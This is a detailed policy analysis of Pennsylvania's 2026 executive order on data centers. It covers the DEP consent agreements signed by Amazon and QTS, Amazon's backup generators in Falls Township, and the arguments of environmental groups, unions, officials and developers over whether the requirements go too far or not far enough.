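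The clean energy date moved by a year, although DEP's wording leaves a little doubt. DEP said in one place that the share would reach 32 percent "by 2036" and, more clearly in another, that it would rise to that level "in 2036." If the 500-megawatt campus could stay at 14.5 percent through 2035, it would need about 613,000 fewer megawatt-hours of clean energy that year than under the template. DEP's announcement did not include percentages for the years before 2036, so it is unclear whether the agreements kept the steps in 2027 and 2030.

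A bigger uncertainty is whether electricity from existing clean plants counts toward the clean energy share. Most accounts of the template include nuclear power in that share, and Fair Shake and PennFuture noted that a developer can buy clean energy as well as build it. If the Susquehanna plant qualifies, Amazon might meet the 32 percent target in Salem Township years early without adding any clean power to the grid. QTS has agreed to use new generation, so it would probably have more work to do.

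The job and investment minimums are unlikely to change what Amazon does. They total 150 permanent jobs and $750 million across its three sites, compared with the 1,250 jobs and $20 billion that Amazon announced for the whole state in 2025. A year before it signed, Amazon had already spent more than three times the $250 million minimum in Falls Township. DEP did not specify whether that earlier spending counts, but a campus of this size would probably meet the minimum either way. The minimums are more useful as a safeguard in case a company scales back its plans.

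The agreements may also have kept the template's wage rules. DEP called the construction jobs "good-paying" and gave no wage for the permanent ones, but its public summary of the long agreements may have left out the exact figures.

Amazon and QTS went further than the template requires, because they already had community benefit agreements in place. A developer could satisfy the template by offering an agreement that the municipality then turned down. QTS promised to improve its agreement, which suggests that the agreement fell short of what DEP wanted, perhaps because QTS had negotiated it before the order. DEP did not describe the improvements.

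The agreements also appear to require broader outside verification than the template. Both companies must report every year on how they are meeting their commitments, and an independent party must check their figures on energy, water, jobs and investment. The only outside check in Morgan Lewis's summary of the template is the certification of the building's efficiency. But a summary of a 33-page document could easily omit a verification clause, so the requirement may not be new.

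DEP's announcement did not mention several of the template's more specific terms, including the three air-quality monitors, the solar-ready roofs, the emissions standard for backup generators and the payments that developers can make if they miss their clean energy share. DEP may have kept all of these terms and summarized them as the "strict environmental standards" that it said both companies would meet.

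### What signing means for permits

Under the agreements, Amazon and QTS must still apply for each permit they need, and DEP can approve an application only if it meets the ordinary legal requirements. DEP could refuse a developer a permit to fill a wetland or discharge wastewater even if the developer had complied fully with its consent agreement.

Amazon also did not need the agreements to keep its existing permits. DEP had approved generators at Salem and Falls long before December. Two days before the announcement, *DEP Approves 280 Gas-Fired and 3 Diesel Generators at Falls Township* (Mychalejko, 2026) reported that DEP had just approved another 283 at Falls.

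All four projects already had their local approvals, so Amazon and QTS benefited much less than most developers would from the earlier review that comes with signing. DEP could have begun reviewing the applications even if the companies had refused to sign, as long as the projects also had any water and wastewater authorizations they needed.

The agreements let the companies receive permits one at a time. If QTS applies for an earthmoving permit and an air permit, for example, DEP can issue the first while it is still reviewing the second, and QTS can start preparing the ground. Without the agreement, QTS would have to wait until DEP had reviewed every application. Receiving permits separately could save a good deal of time on a campus that takes years to build.

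Signing also meets the new condition for the sales tax exemption, which may have mattered more to these two companies than the permits. A company that spent the $250 million minimum at a site entirely on eligible equipment would save $15 million in tax there. The actual savings could be far larger, because a big AI data center can hold billions of dollars' worth of chips, and its operator has to replace them every few years.

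## The case for the agreements

State officials argue that the agreements fix a weakness in the earlier voluntary standards. A developer needs its permits before construction but carries out many of its promises, such as careful water use and payments to the community, over the years that follow. A PennFuture lawyer told Spotlight PA (2026) in March that the developer therefore "gets all the benefits on the front end," and that the state would have few options if the developer broke its word.

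### Promises that the state can enforce

A consent agreement gives the state a way to respond when a developer breaks a promise. Suppose a developer promises 50 permanent jobs and has filled only 20 by the deadline. Under the voluntary standards, the state could have dropped the project from Fast Track, but that would hardly matter to a developer that already had its permits. Under the Amazon and QTS agreements, DEP can charge $25,000 a day, or about $9.1 million if the jobs stayed unfilled for a year.

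In December, John Ryder, the DEP deputy secretary who oversees its regional offices, said the agreements "put enforceable commitments in place" and that the first two signers had shown "responsible development is possible when there are guardrails," according to PA Environment Digest. Amazon and QTS have accepted duties that DEP can enforce, but the second claim is premature because they have yet to carry out most of those duties.

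The change from voluntary to binding rules won over at least one skeptic. In March, Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania doubted that the standards would work if Shapiro only rewarded developers for following them. By August, she praised the order for "maximizing his authority to regulate data centers under current law" (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *What People Are Saying About Governor Shapiro's Action*, 2026).

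### What developers get in return

Shapiro says he acted alone because the Senate would not vote on his rules. He therefore had to use what a governor already controls, mainly the Department of Revenue's guidelines for the sales tax exemption and the way DEP handles applications.

The state has a good deal of leverage over developers. The law firm Saul Ewing advised them that a consent agreement is the only way to speed up any part of the process. According to K&L Gates, another law firm, the order can work like a moratorium for a developer that refuses to sign.

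The quicker review that officials present as a reward resembles the treatment every developer used to get. Before August, DEP issued each data center permit when it was ready, whether or not the project was on Fast Track. Developers that sign keep most of that arrangement, and the others lose it. This makes the offer easier to reconcile with Shapiro's view that data centers should not get special treatment on speed.

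Revenue Secretary Pat Browne made a similar case for the tax rule, arguing that the exemption is valuable enough to justify asking for strict standards in return, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2026).

Townships may also benefit when a developer signs. Saul Ewing pointed out that if the developer does not, the municipality must decide without input from DEP. If DEP is already reviewing the project, township supervisors could learn about a wetlands or stormwater problem before they vote. Shapiro did not mention this advantage in his speech at the signing, but it gives local officials a good reason to prefer developers that sign.

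### Local approval and speculative projects

Shapiro described the local approval rule as a veto. In remarks that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office published, he said the state would turn down any project that lacked the local community's approval. Aton and Marshall, who are outside the administration, similarly reported in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (2026) that the order stops short of a moratorium but will effectively halt new projects that local officials oppose.

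The administration prefers this approach to a statewide ban because some places may want a data center, or at least not mind one. Sam Robinson, the governor's deputy chief of staff, told a state board that parts of Pennsylvania have "one house every square mile" and that perhaps nobody there would object, according to Meyer.

The local veto lasts only as long as the municipality's refusal stands. In his speech, Shapiro described a developer in Montgomery County who was suing to build data centers over local opposition, and promised that such projects "won't happen on my watch." But Pennsylvania municipalities cannot exclude data centers altogether, and if a court overturned a township's refusal, the developer would presumably have the local approval that DEP requires. DEP could still deny a permit on environmental grounds, and Shapiro said this developer had no realistic way to get power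 soon, but neither obstacle depends on the township's consent.

Officials also expect the rule to discourage the speculative projects that Shapiro blamed for alarming residents. Some business and civic leaders in northeastern Pennsylvania share the concern. John Yudichak, president of Luzerne County Community College, complained that land speculators were operating "under the flag of data center development" and had "clouded the issue" for others. John Augustine, head of the regional development group Penn's Northeast, welcomed having published rules. Both statements appear in *What They Are Saying* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026).

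The rule should deter speculators who need state permits, but others can make money without them. Rezoning alone can raise the price of land, and an owner does not need a DEP permit to sell it. The landowners' group in Salem Township praised the October rezoning, Bisnow reported. The group's asking price works out to at least $310,000 an acre, even if its members own the whole district. The order does not stop landowners elsewhere from seeking similar rezoning before any technology company has agreed to come.

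### What the supporters still want

Most of the endorsements come from collections that the Governor's Office published in August, so they lean in its favor, though most of the supporters still asked for more. The endorsements also concern the order, not the signed agreements, which are in some respects easier on developers than the template.

The building trades unions want the construction work and want to avoid the moratoriums that several other states have adopted. Rob Bair, who leads the unions' state council, said Pennsylvania did not have to choose between good construction jobs and protecting consumers. Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America, argued that a moratorium would let other countries take the lead in AI, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *A Model for the Nation* (2026).

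Booker and Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions, want project labor agreements. A developer or builder signs these contracts with unions before work starts, and they set the pay and conditions for everyone on the job. The template's prevailing wage requirement is weaker, because a nonunion contractor can pay those wages and still win the work. DEP did not mention project labor agreements at any of the four sites in its announcement.

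Booker also said data centers should return as much power to the grid as they take from it. Amazon's terms for Salem and Falls townships probably do not meet this test, since the $300 million pledge appears to take the place of at least some of the new power the template would have required.

The Pennsylvania State Association of Township Supervisors supports the order mainly because it lets local officials decide first. David Sanko, its executive director, argued that these officials know their communities and have to answer to the residents. Sanko said earlier governors had only "talked the talk" about cooperating with local governments. He told Meyer he hoped the state would give the same priority to local decisions on other kinds of development.

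The order's ban on nondisclosure agreements does not cover counties, so county commissioners can still sign them. Dave Glass, a Clearfield County commissioner, welcomed the ban as though it covered counties: "I said I'd never sign one, and now none of us will." James Malone, a Democratic state senator, wants a law that would let municipalities pause all data center development while they update their zoning, a power the order does not give them.

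The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a national environmental group, supports the order because it links lower bills to cleaner power. Its president, Manish Bapna, called affordable energy and clean energy "the same goal." He described the order's reach more cautiously than Shapiro did, crediting it with "strongly encouraging" data centers to pay for their own power and grid upgrades.

The NRDC wants the legislature to "finish the job." The Environmental Defense Fund also called for legislation to make the protections last. The Sierra Club's Pennsylvania chapter named House Bill 1834, which has passed the House and would impose binding safeguards on data centers. Moms Clean Air Force, which campaigns against air pollution, was more concerned about the hundreds of diesel and gas backup generators that a site can have. It wants clean energy and batteries to play a much larger part.

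Some of these groups helped shape the policy they were praising. Molly Parzen, the executive director of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania, said Shapiro had brought environmental and labor advocates "to the table to develop a response." Parzen still called the order "only a first step" and said Pennsylvania was behind neighboring states.

Ratepayer advocates have a narrower aim. Patrick Cicero of the Pennsylvania Utility Law Project, which represents low-income customers, argued that power was becoming both scarce and expensive. He wanted to prevent a system in which very rich companies get "economic windfalls" while a grandmother gets a bill she cannot pay.

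Much of what these advocates want is up to the PUC, which the order can only lobby. Mark Szybist, the governor's special counsel for energy affordability, warned that without new PUC rules, data centers could still make the grid less reliable and push unfair costs onto other customers. The order directs Szybist's office to seek three changes:

- When the grid is short of power, utilities would cut off data centers before other customers.
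- PJM plans "reliability backstop" auctions to get new power plants built for data centers. Utilities would charge the cost to data centers alone.
- Forecasts of data center demand would become more accurate and more open to the public. An inflated forecast can lead the region to pay for power plants that it does not need.

The PUC's chairman, Steve DeFrank, endorsed the order and said that "growth should pay for growth," but his endorsement does not commit the commission to any of these rules.

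### Why Amazon and QTS signed

DEP's announcement quoted neither company. The best evidence of their reasons is what they have said about similar promises elsewhere.

In March 2026, Amazon and six other large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new power for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Three months later, Amazon wrote to the governor of Texas about the state's standards. In a statement on the letter, Amazon agreed that data centers should "fully pay for their own energy infrastructure costs" and said it already did.

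Amazon had therefore accepted the main idea behind Pennsylvania's energy terms before Shapiro signed his order. But the federal pledge is not a regulation, and the consent agreements add daily penalties and outside checks.

QTS agreed to follow the Texas standards, though it did not sign the White House pledge. The Post-Register's *Data center companies agree to meet Texas’ new power, water standards* reports that QTS said it would work with officials, utilities and communities there so that its investments benefited Texans. Texas can refuse to connect a data center to the grid if the company does not cooperate with an audit of its power and water plans, so QTS had already accepted conditions that the state had some power to enforce.

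These statements do not explain why the companies accepted Pennsylvania's clean energy share or its job minimums. The sales tax exemption and the chance to receive permits one at a time are more obvious reasons to sign.

### Why the signatures took until December

It is not clear why none of the projects formerly on Fast Track had signed by October 28, ten weeks after the order. Negotiating each agreement from a long template takes time. Permits that DEP had already issued remained valid, so a developer with no new application to file had little reason to hurry. A developer without a tenant may not have known how much power it would need, which would have made it hard to promise to match it.

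DEP did not say what had changed by December. It also did not say whether any of the four sites had been on Fast Track, so the first signers may not be developers that had held out in October.

Local votes do not explain the timing very well. All four sites had their main approvals by October 27, the day before Malone published the finding. Schuylkill County accepted Amazon's $15.5 million in late November, and this may have settled one of the last questions about the Kline site, but it would not explain the timing at the other three. The election for governor also fell between the finding and the agreements. Some developers may have waited to see whether a new governor would withdraw the order, though there is no direct evidence that Amazon or QTS did.

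### What the first signers can tell us about other developers

The agreements are good evidence that large companies will accept a negotiated version of the requirements, but much weaker evidence about the developers Shapiro was most worried about. Amazon will use its own data centers, can pay for them, and already had power contracts for two of its three sites. QTS has Blackstone's financial backing and a master plan that its township has approved.

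A smaller company could find the terms much harder to meet. The minimums of $250 million in investment and 50 permanent jobs are the same for a 30-megawatt data center as for Amazon's thousand-acre campus. The smaller company would also have to arrange new power, perhaps before it had a tenant whose payments could help finance the power.

The state's offer is also least attractive where local opposition is strongest. If a developer in Archbald signed, DEP could start its review early but would issue no permits until the borough approved the project. The tax exemption would be worth little until the developer could build. The first four sites don't show whether a developer would accept the requirements under those conditions, because local officials had already said yes to all four.

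## The case that the requirements ask too little

Local officials approved all four sites, but many people near at least one of them disagree with that decision. Nearly 5,000 people have signed a petition for a moratorium on data centers in Falls Township, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could a Bucks County Amazon data center be affected* (2026).

Three groups have led the criticism statewide: PennFuture; Food & Water Watch, a national group that campaigns against gas drilling; and the Better Path Coalition, which brings together grassroots environmental groups in the state. They object that most of the power for data centers can still come from gas and that projects approved early don't have to follow the rules. PennFuture and Food & Water Watch want a moratorium while the state writes proper regulations.

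### Objections to the voluntary standards

Some of the harshest criticism dates from before the August order, when a developer could ignore the standards with few consequences. In May, PennFuture said the standards "are unenforceable and could easily be discarded" (Hundt, *Shapiro administration releases development standards for data centers*). Food & Water Watch dismissed them as "voluntary half-measures" (*Shapiro Unveils Weak GRID Plan to Guide Data Center Expansion*), and the Better Path Coalition called them "strictly performative" (Huangpu, 2026, *Shapiro pitches data center incentives, not regulations, as budget deadline approaches*).

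As stated, these objections no longer apply to Amazon and QTS, which have signed agreements with daily penalties. But PennFuture also complained that the standards were "neither laws nor regulations," which is still true of an executive order.

A developer can also still refuse to sign. If it accepts slower permits and gives up the tax exemption, the order doesn't require it to bring new power or sign a community benefit agreement. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell University, warned before the order that incentives "should not substitute a minimum public protection for all," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gov. Josh Shapiro’s admin consulted with Amazon and data centers*. The administration responds that hardly anyone will build with slower permits and no exemption, Meyer reported.

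Food & Water Watch opposes the tax exemption and other state help altogether, and said Shapiro should "prohibit data center developers from receiving that support in the first place." Concerned Citizens of Montour County, a residents' group, backs a bill to repeal the exemption. The bill was stuck in a House committee in April. The order does not address this objection, because it keeps the exemption for developers that sign.

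### How much of the power can come from gas

Neither the order nor the signed agreements resolved the objection about gas. The agreements require 32 percent clean energy by 2036. DEP's summary describes nothing that would prevent the companies from getting the other 68 percent from gas, which Pennsylvania produces more of than any state except Texas.

For the 500-megawatt campus in the earlier example, 68 percent is about 2.4 million megawatt-hours a year. An efficient new gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the campus could be responsible for about 950,000 tons a year, roughly as much as 200,000 cars emit.

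DEP described the companies' energy commitments as "new power, clean power," PA Environment Digest reported. The state can fairly reply that a developer that doesn't sign has no clean energy minimum to meet. But the requirement for new power is mainly meant to protect electricity bills, and a gas plant can do that as well as a clean one. Critics worried about the climate or drilling want something the requirements were only partly designed to deliver.

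### Amazon's backup generators in Falls Township

Gas is also central to the dispute in Falls Township, but there the concern is backup generators, which would run when the regular power supply fails. Amazon plans 10 data center buildings totaling 2 million square feet on about 250 acres, and the project is further along than most in the region.

DEP has approved 359 generators for the site under two permits. The first covers 72 large diesel generators and four smaller ones, with a combined output of about 200 megawatts. The second covers three more diesels and 280 gas generators of 3 megawatts each, or 840 megawatts of gas power. Judging by this capacity, the finished campus could draw several hundred megawatts, even if Amazon is installing more backup than it needs.

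DEP's documents and the state's official bulletin seem to disagree about when DEP approved the first permit. The main dates are as follows:

- **July 25, 2025:** DEP issued the permit for the 76 diesel generators, the date on Pennsylvania DEP's *Plan Approval No. 09-0261* (2025).
- **September 2025:** Amazon began installing them. It started testing them in April 2026.
- **April 2026:** Amazon applied for the other 283 generators. DEP took comments from April 25 to May 25 and had not scheduled a hearing, according to PA Environment Digest's *DEP Invites Comments On Air Permit For Amazon Data Services* (2026).
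- **July 14, 2026:** DEP held a public meeting, then took comments again from July 18 to August 16.
- **November 7, 2026:** The state bulletin carried a notice that DEP had issued the permit for the 76 diesel generators.
- **Late November 2026:** DEP approved the 283 generators. Melinda Rizzo of the Bucks County Beacon reported the approval on December 2, two days before DEP announced the consent agreements.

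July 2025 is the correct date for the first permit. The permit number and generators in the November notice match those in the 2025 permit exactly, although PA Environment Digest's *DEP Issues Air Quality Permit To Amazon Data Services* (2026) suggested that the notice might cover only some of the generators or that Amazon had changed its plans.

The notice may have been about extending the trial period. The 2025 permit allows a trial of up to 180 days once the engines start running, after which Amazon needs an extension from DEP or a long-term operating permit. If the trial began with the tests in April 2026, it would have ended around October. Alternatively, DEP may have published the notice late. Either way, people had 30 days, until December 7, to appeal to the Environmental Hearing Board, which hears challenges to DEP's decisions. Amazon had been installing the generators for more than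 a year when the notice appeared.

### What the generators may emit

DEP's fact sheet says the generators may run only during power cuts and for limited testing and maintenance. Pennsylvania DEP's *Plan Approval No. 09-0261A*, the draft of the second permit, also bars Amazon from using them to reduce its demand at peak times or to supply the grid for money. Without that rule, Amazon could use the gas engines as a large power plant.

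The draft sets yearly limits for the whole site, including the diesels DEP approved in 2025:

| Pollutant | Yearly limit | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | Less than 25 tons | Help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog |
| Volatile organic compounds | Less than 25 tons | Also help form ozone |
| Carbon monoxide | Less than 100 tons | Poisonous at high concentrations |
| Formaldehyde | Less than 10 tons | Can cause cancer |

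In southeastern Pennsylvania, a site that can emit more than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review. Amazon's engines could exceed that amount if they ran all year, but Amazon avoids the stricter review by limiting how much fuel they burn. It did not ask for a higher limit when it applied for the 283 additional generators. The draft counts any later expansion on neighboring land as part of the same site, so Amazon could not stay under the threshold by dividing the campus into separate projects.

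DEP expects the site's actual emissions of nitrogen oxides to be similar to those of some hospitals, universities and snack food factories. The draft makes this plausible. It allows each gas engine 0.18 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, so if all 280 ran for 50 hours in a year, the total would be:

280 engines × 0.18 pounds × 50 hours = 2,520 pounds, or about 1.3 tons

The gas engines would have to run together for about 990 hours, or 41 days, to reach 25 tons by themselves. Actual emissions would be somewhat higher because pollution controls work poorly until they warm up, and the diesels' emissions count toward the same limit.

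A yearly limit gives less assurance about pollution on a single day. Food & Water Watch pointed out that the power could fail during a heat wave, when ozone is often at its worst. The draft bans daytime testing from May through September on days with a poor ozone forecast, but Amazon could still run hundreds of engines at once if the grid failed on such a day. Karen Feridun, a co-founder of the Better Path Coalition, told the Bucks County Beacon that the public had "every right to be concerned" about adding 283 generators to the 76 already approved.

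### Whether early projects escape the rules

DEP was still reviewing Amazon's application for the second batch of generators when Shapiro signed the order. The order's permit rules cover only applications filed after August 18, but Meyer reported that existing projects would have to comply with the GRID Requirements to get any remaining permits one at a time, so it is unclear which rules DEP applied to these generators. The difference for air pollution is small, because the template requires Tier 4-equivalent controls on backup diesels and the 72 large generators in Falls Township meet that standard. The four smaller generators in the first permit have Tier 2 engines with no added controls, and the draft of the second permit allowed one more Tier 2 engine and two Tier 3 engines.

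Seven small engines out of 359 will not determine air quality in Bucks County, but a new project that signed the template would have to install cleaner ones. DEP did not say in its December announcement whether Amazon's agreement requires the company to upgrade or replace the seven.

State officials had told Amazon to expect lenient treatment of its existing projects. Rick Siger, the head of DCED, the state's economic development department, wrote in a February 3, 2026 email that the new approach would "not look back at projects or agreements already in place." PA Environment Digest's *Concerned Citizens Of Montour County* (2026) published much of the email.

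The claim that early projects escape the requirements has weakened since the spring, because Amazon has signed agreements for both of its older sites. These include the clean energy share, annual reports and penalties, none of which would have applied if Amazon had relied on Siger's assurance. But Amazon still got easier terms than a later project would, because it kept its earlier permits and the $300 million pledge seems to replace at least some of the new power that a later project would have to bring.

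### Residents' complaints about notice

Falls Township residents told the Bucks County Beacon in May that township officials had left them "in the dark" about Amazon's plans and that they had little time to respond. The paper repeated the complaint in a December report, on which the township declined to comment.

The residents have a good argument about timing. The supervisors approved the campus in March 2025, but Amazon and Shapiro didn't announce it until June, so many residents learned that Amazon was coming only after the most important local vote.

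DEP gave residents more opportunities to speak, but on a narrower question. Pennsylvania DEP's *DEP to Host Community Meeting on Proposed Air Quality Permit* (2026), issued the day before the July meeting, named representatives of Amazon, the site's developer NorthPoint, the gas pipeline company Williams and the electric utility PECO as speakers. DEP had already been inviting people to send questions by July 8. The meeting was tense, and nearby residents opposed the project, according to WHYY's *Amazon to install 280 gas-fired generators at Bucks County data center site* (2026).

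DEP received 1,236 comments on the second permit and said it would give them equal weight. Food & Water Watch organized comments from 407 people who urged DEP to reject the permit (*400+ PA Residents Tell DEP to Reject Amazon Permit for Gas-Fired Generators*, 2026). Only 30 of the 407 were from Bucks County, so the petition and the meeting are better evidence of what local people thought.

DEP does not decide air permits by counting comments. It could consider only comments about the air permit itself, and it told people with concerns about noise, light or the location to contact the township, which had approved the project 16 months earlier.

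After another heated meeting in July, the township supervisors declared part of the zoning rules for data centers "substantively invalid" and asked staff to consider changes. "We heard the people," said supervisor John Palmer. The changes could affect later projects but not Amazon's.

For new projects, the order addresses these complaints by requiring local approval before any state permit and requiring developers that sign to name the companies involved. Residents may still not hear about a project before the township votes, because a developer can ask local officials to keep it secret. The extra public meetings in the template would help if the developer held them early enough.

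### What the emails show about the drafting

Colby Wesner, a pediatrician in Montour County, used the Right-to-Know Law to obtain emails between state officials and the data center industry. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, first reported on them. Wesner and other activists cite the emails as evidence that the industry helped write its own rules.

The earliest disputed emails date from April 2025, two months before Amazon announced its $20 billion investment. State officials offered the company "exclusive early access" to a permitting program not yet open to the public. Heatmap reporter Jael Holzman told Grant in *Governor Shapiro courted new data centers. Then public opinion shifted* that the memo was marked as subject to a nondisclosure agreement. The administration replied that Amazon never used the program, that DEP still decides on permits, and that DCED routinely signs nondisclosure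 agreements with companies considering the state. Its reply did not explain why one company should have heard about the program first.

Siger emailed Amazon on the morning of the February budget address, a few hours before Shapiro announced the GRID principles. Officials had discussed them with Amazon the day before. Siger described the principles as voluntary and said Shapiro was "not proposing to ban or even discourage" data centers that declined to follow them. He compared them to LEED certification for buildings, saying developers that followed good practices would get the state's stamp of approval and more of its help.

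An official then sent an Amazon lobbyist a "feedback draft." In March, Sam Robinson, the deputy chief of staff, asked for marked-up copies from Amazon and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon replied that it looked forward to providing feedback. The company later declined to tell the Inquirer what part it played in the drafting.

The coalition commented on several drafts and supported most of the measures, but it had "significant concerns," particularly about the clean energy share. The state kept the share in the May standards and in the template. Dan Diorio, an executive at the coalition, called the conditions for the tax exemption "extensive" compared with those in the 37 other states that offer one. Shapiro imposed them anyway in August. The signed agreements delayed the 32 percent share by a year, but the emails date from months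 earlier, and nothing in them links that change to a request from Amazon.

One developer, Brian O'Neill, asked for much more when he wrote on March 6 to Benjamin Kirshner, the state's chief transformation and opportunity officer. He said Amazon would not start any more projects in Pennsylvania until it was certain that its existing ones could go ahead. He wanted anyone who appealed a data center's zoning or permits to post a bond worth twice the damage that the delay might cause. In his example, the bond for a $2 billion project would be $4 billion. Hardly any resident or nonprofit could afford that.

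O'Neill also asked for a right to build on any site with suitable zoning. The released emails include no reply from Kirshner, and published accounts of the standards and the order mention neither proposal. O'Neill still had help from other state officials. *How Pennsylvania Governor's Office Helped Push for Huge Data Centers* (Donnelly, 2026) describes behind-the-scenes talks to clear the way for his project in Upper Merion Township, outside Philadelphia. More than 200 people filled the hall when he presented it on May 27, the day Shapiro released the full standards.

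The administration told Huangpu that it had also consulted unions, local governments and environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, and that this was "typical in any policy development process." You agreed that governments should talk to industry, but said they should then decide independently and "disclose transparently." The administration refused to release the earlier drafts with the companies' comments, so the public cannot tell which terms the industry removed or softened before May.

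The emails are good evidence that Amazon had unusual access, but weaker evidence that the industry got the rules it wanted, because Shapiro kept the clean energy share and, in August, went well beyond the voluntary scheme Siger had described. Wesner called the May standards "a public relations stunt" but said that if executive action was a sign the governor was listening, "then great for him."

### The argument for a moratorium

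PennFuture wanted a moratorium until more regulations were in place. Food & Water Watch asked the legislature for a moratorium on August 17, the day before Shapiro signed the order, and argued that the governor had put Amazon's interests ahead of Pennsylvanians'. It also complained that the new state budget contained no data center regulations, although the Inquirer counted one new requirement.

Falls Township illustrates the case for a pause. DEP approved the first generators in July 2025, Shapiro published his standards ten months later, and the order followed in August 2026. Each new rule came after Amazon had received approvals or filed applications under the old ones. A moratorium on new state permits at the start of 2026 would have held up the 280 gas generators until there were rules for them.

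A pause would also give legislators time to deal with problems that the order cannot fix. DEP has no authority over noise or light, and a governor cannot give it that authority by executive order. The order directs DEP to recommend new regulations for backup generators but lets the agency keep issuing permits in the meantime.

Whether a moratorium would have helped people already living near a data center would have depended on how legislators wrote it. A pause on new permits would not have stopped Amazon from using permits it already had. To stop work in Falls Township, the legislature would have had to halt construction that the state and the township had both approved, a much more drastic step that would probably have ended up in court.

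The administration's reply, as Robinson told a state board, was that it wanted to respect local decisions but that "we don't want to say there's nowhere" a data center can go. This is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban but a less convincing one to a temporary pause, after which willing communities could still accept projects.

A moratorium has become more politically plausible. Rob Bair, the building trades leader, told Huangpu in June that some House Democrats would vote against Shapiro's proposal because they wanted a moratorium instead. Meyer reported in August that a growing number of lawmakers supported one. PA Environment Digest reported that Democrats won control of the state Senate in November and kept the House and the governor's office. Republicans will therefore lose the Senate majority that had stalled data center bills. The main obstacle may now be Shapiro, who could veto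 a moratorium and has so far preferred to set conditions.

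## The case that the requirements burden development too much

The data center industry has the opposite complaint from the environmental groups. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes Amazon, said in August that it was "important that rules are not changed midstream" for genuine projects, and warned against "one-size-fits-all policies that stifle investment and job creation," according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026).

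The more detailed arguments come from law firms that advise developers and from Wall Street analysts, not from developers themselves. At the signing, Shapiro attacked Montgomery County developer Brian O'Neill without naming him. A representative for O'Neill told WHYY that O'Neill had no comment.

### How much time the order adds

K&L Gates wrote that a developer that refuses to sign cannot run its local and DEP reviews at the same time, and so loses "the flexibility that makes an aggressive timeline possible in the first place."

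Suppose that local review and DEP review each take 18 months, and that DEP finishes with the earthmoving permit after six. The developer files everything as early as the rules allow and eventually gets every approval:

| | Can start moving earth | Has all its state permits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| Under the order, signs | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Under the order, does not sign | Month 36 | Month 36 |

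Refusing to sign delays this developer by 18 months. In general, the delay equals the length of the shorter review, because a developer that signs waits only for the longer one, while a developer that refuses waits for both, one after the other. DEP took about seven months to approve Amazon's second set of generators in Falls Township. Refusing would add only that long if DEP reviewed a whole project as quickly, but the generators' approval was a single air permit, and a whole project needs several.

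The table slightly understates the time for developers that sign. They must finish negotiating the agreement before filing any new application, and the first signatures came three and a half months after the order. If negotiations took that long and began on the same day as the local review, DEP would finish in month 21 or 22. Later negotiations may go faster, since DEP and developers now have four signed agreements to work from.

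Developers that sign also can't start site work early, which in this example delays them by a year. The state did this to keep developers from breaking ground while a township was still deciding.

Amazon's projects suggest that the local approval rule would not always cause a delay. Falls Township's supervisors approved the campus there four months before DEP issued its first air permit. Salem Township's supervisors approved the master plan about 18 months before DEP approved the generators. The rule would not have delayed either air permit if the order had been in force and Amazon had signed.

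Local review can also be fairly quick where officials want the project. In Kline Township, the supervisors voted only three months after the first public meeting, though Amazon had presumably been talking to the township before that meeting. Other townships may take longer, partly because the state's guide for local governments, according to Power Magazine, urges them to look closely at a project's power supply, grid costs and water use.

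### When the township and the state disagree

Requiring township approval first can create extra work as well as delay. For example, townships and DEP both regulate stormwater, and their engineers normally resolve differences while both reviews are under way. If a developer doesn't sign, the township has to approve a drainage plan before DEP reviews it. DEP might then require a larger basin where the township had approved a parking lot, and the developer would have to go back to the township with a new plan. Bockis and colleagues warned of delays from this kind of conflict, which a developer can largely avoid by signing.

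Some places in Pennsylvania have no zoning. Reed Smith's *Pennsylvania governor signs executive order imposing new requirements on data center development* (2026), a note by another law firm, called it unclear how the local approval rule would work there. The sensible reading is that a developer does not need a zoning approval where none exists, but would still have to satisfy DEP that nothing was missing. Reed Smith described proof of local approval as "another administrative hurdle," which seems fair, although it is a small one compared with an 18-month wait.

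### Lenders and early site work

A delay in permits can also delay financing. Bockis and colleagues noted that funding for large projects often depends on key environmental permits, since few lenders want to finance a building that the state might not allow. While it waits for permits, the developer still has to pay for its land and earlier loans. A developer that borrowed $100 million at 10 percent a year would owe about $15 million in interest over an 18-month delay.

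Bockis and colleagues say the order may also delay grading and tree removal. Both depend on the season. Where protected bats live, for example, developers can often clear trees only in the colder months, so missing a winter by a few weeks could set a project back most of a year.

On financing, state officials can reasonably reply that some developers who can't afford a longer wait may be proposing the speculative projects that Shapiro wanted to stop.

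But a longer wait is a crude way to tell good projects from bad ones. An honest developer with a modest budget may run out of money while a rich speculator can afford to keep the land. Under the order, the honest developer can shorten the wait by signing an agreement, but then it has to find new power.

### New power for smaller developers

The template lets a developer buy new power instead of building a plant, but a small company may have trouble finding a seller. Companies that build power plants usually want a customer that can promise to pay for many years, which would be hard for a developer without a tenant.

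New power is also scarce. PJM's latest capacity auction, for the year beginning in mid-2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the region needs, Power Magazine reported. A developer with a 30-megawatt project would compete for new plants with some of the world's richest companies.

The governor's office hopes to make new power plants easier to build. The order directs DEP to find ways to speed up permits for "clean, reliable, affordable" generation on previously developed land. But K&L Gates noted that the order does not define those words, so a developer planning its own gas plant can't be sure the plant would qualify.

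The governor's energy counsel is seeking PUC rules that would cut off data centers first in a power shortage, except those that had secured new capacity for their full demand. If the PUC agrees, small developers that fail to find new power could also have less reliable service to offer tenants than competitors that found it.

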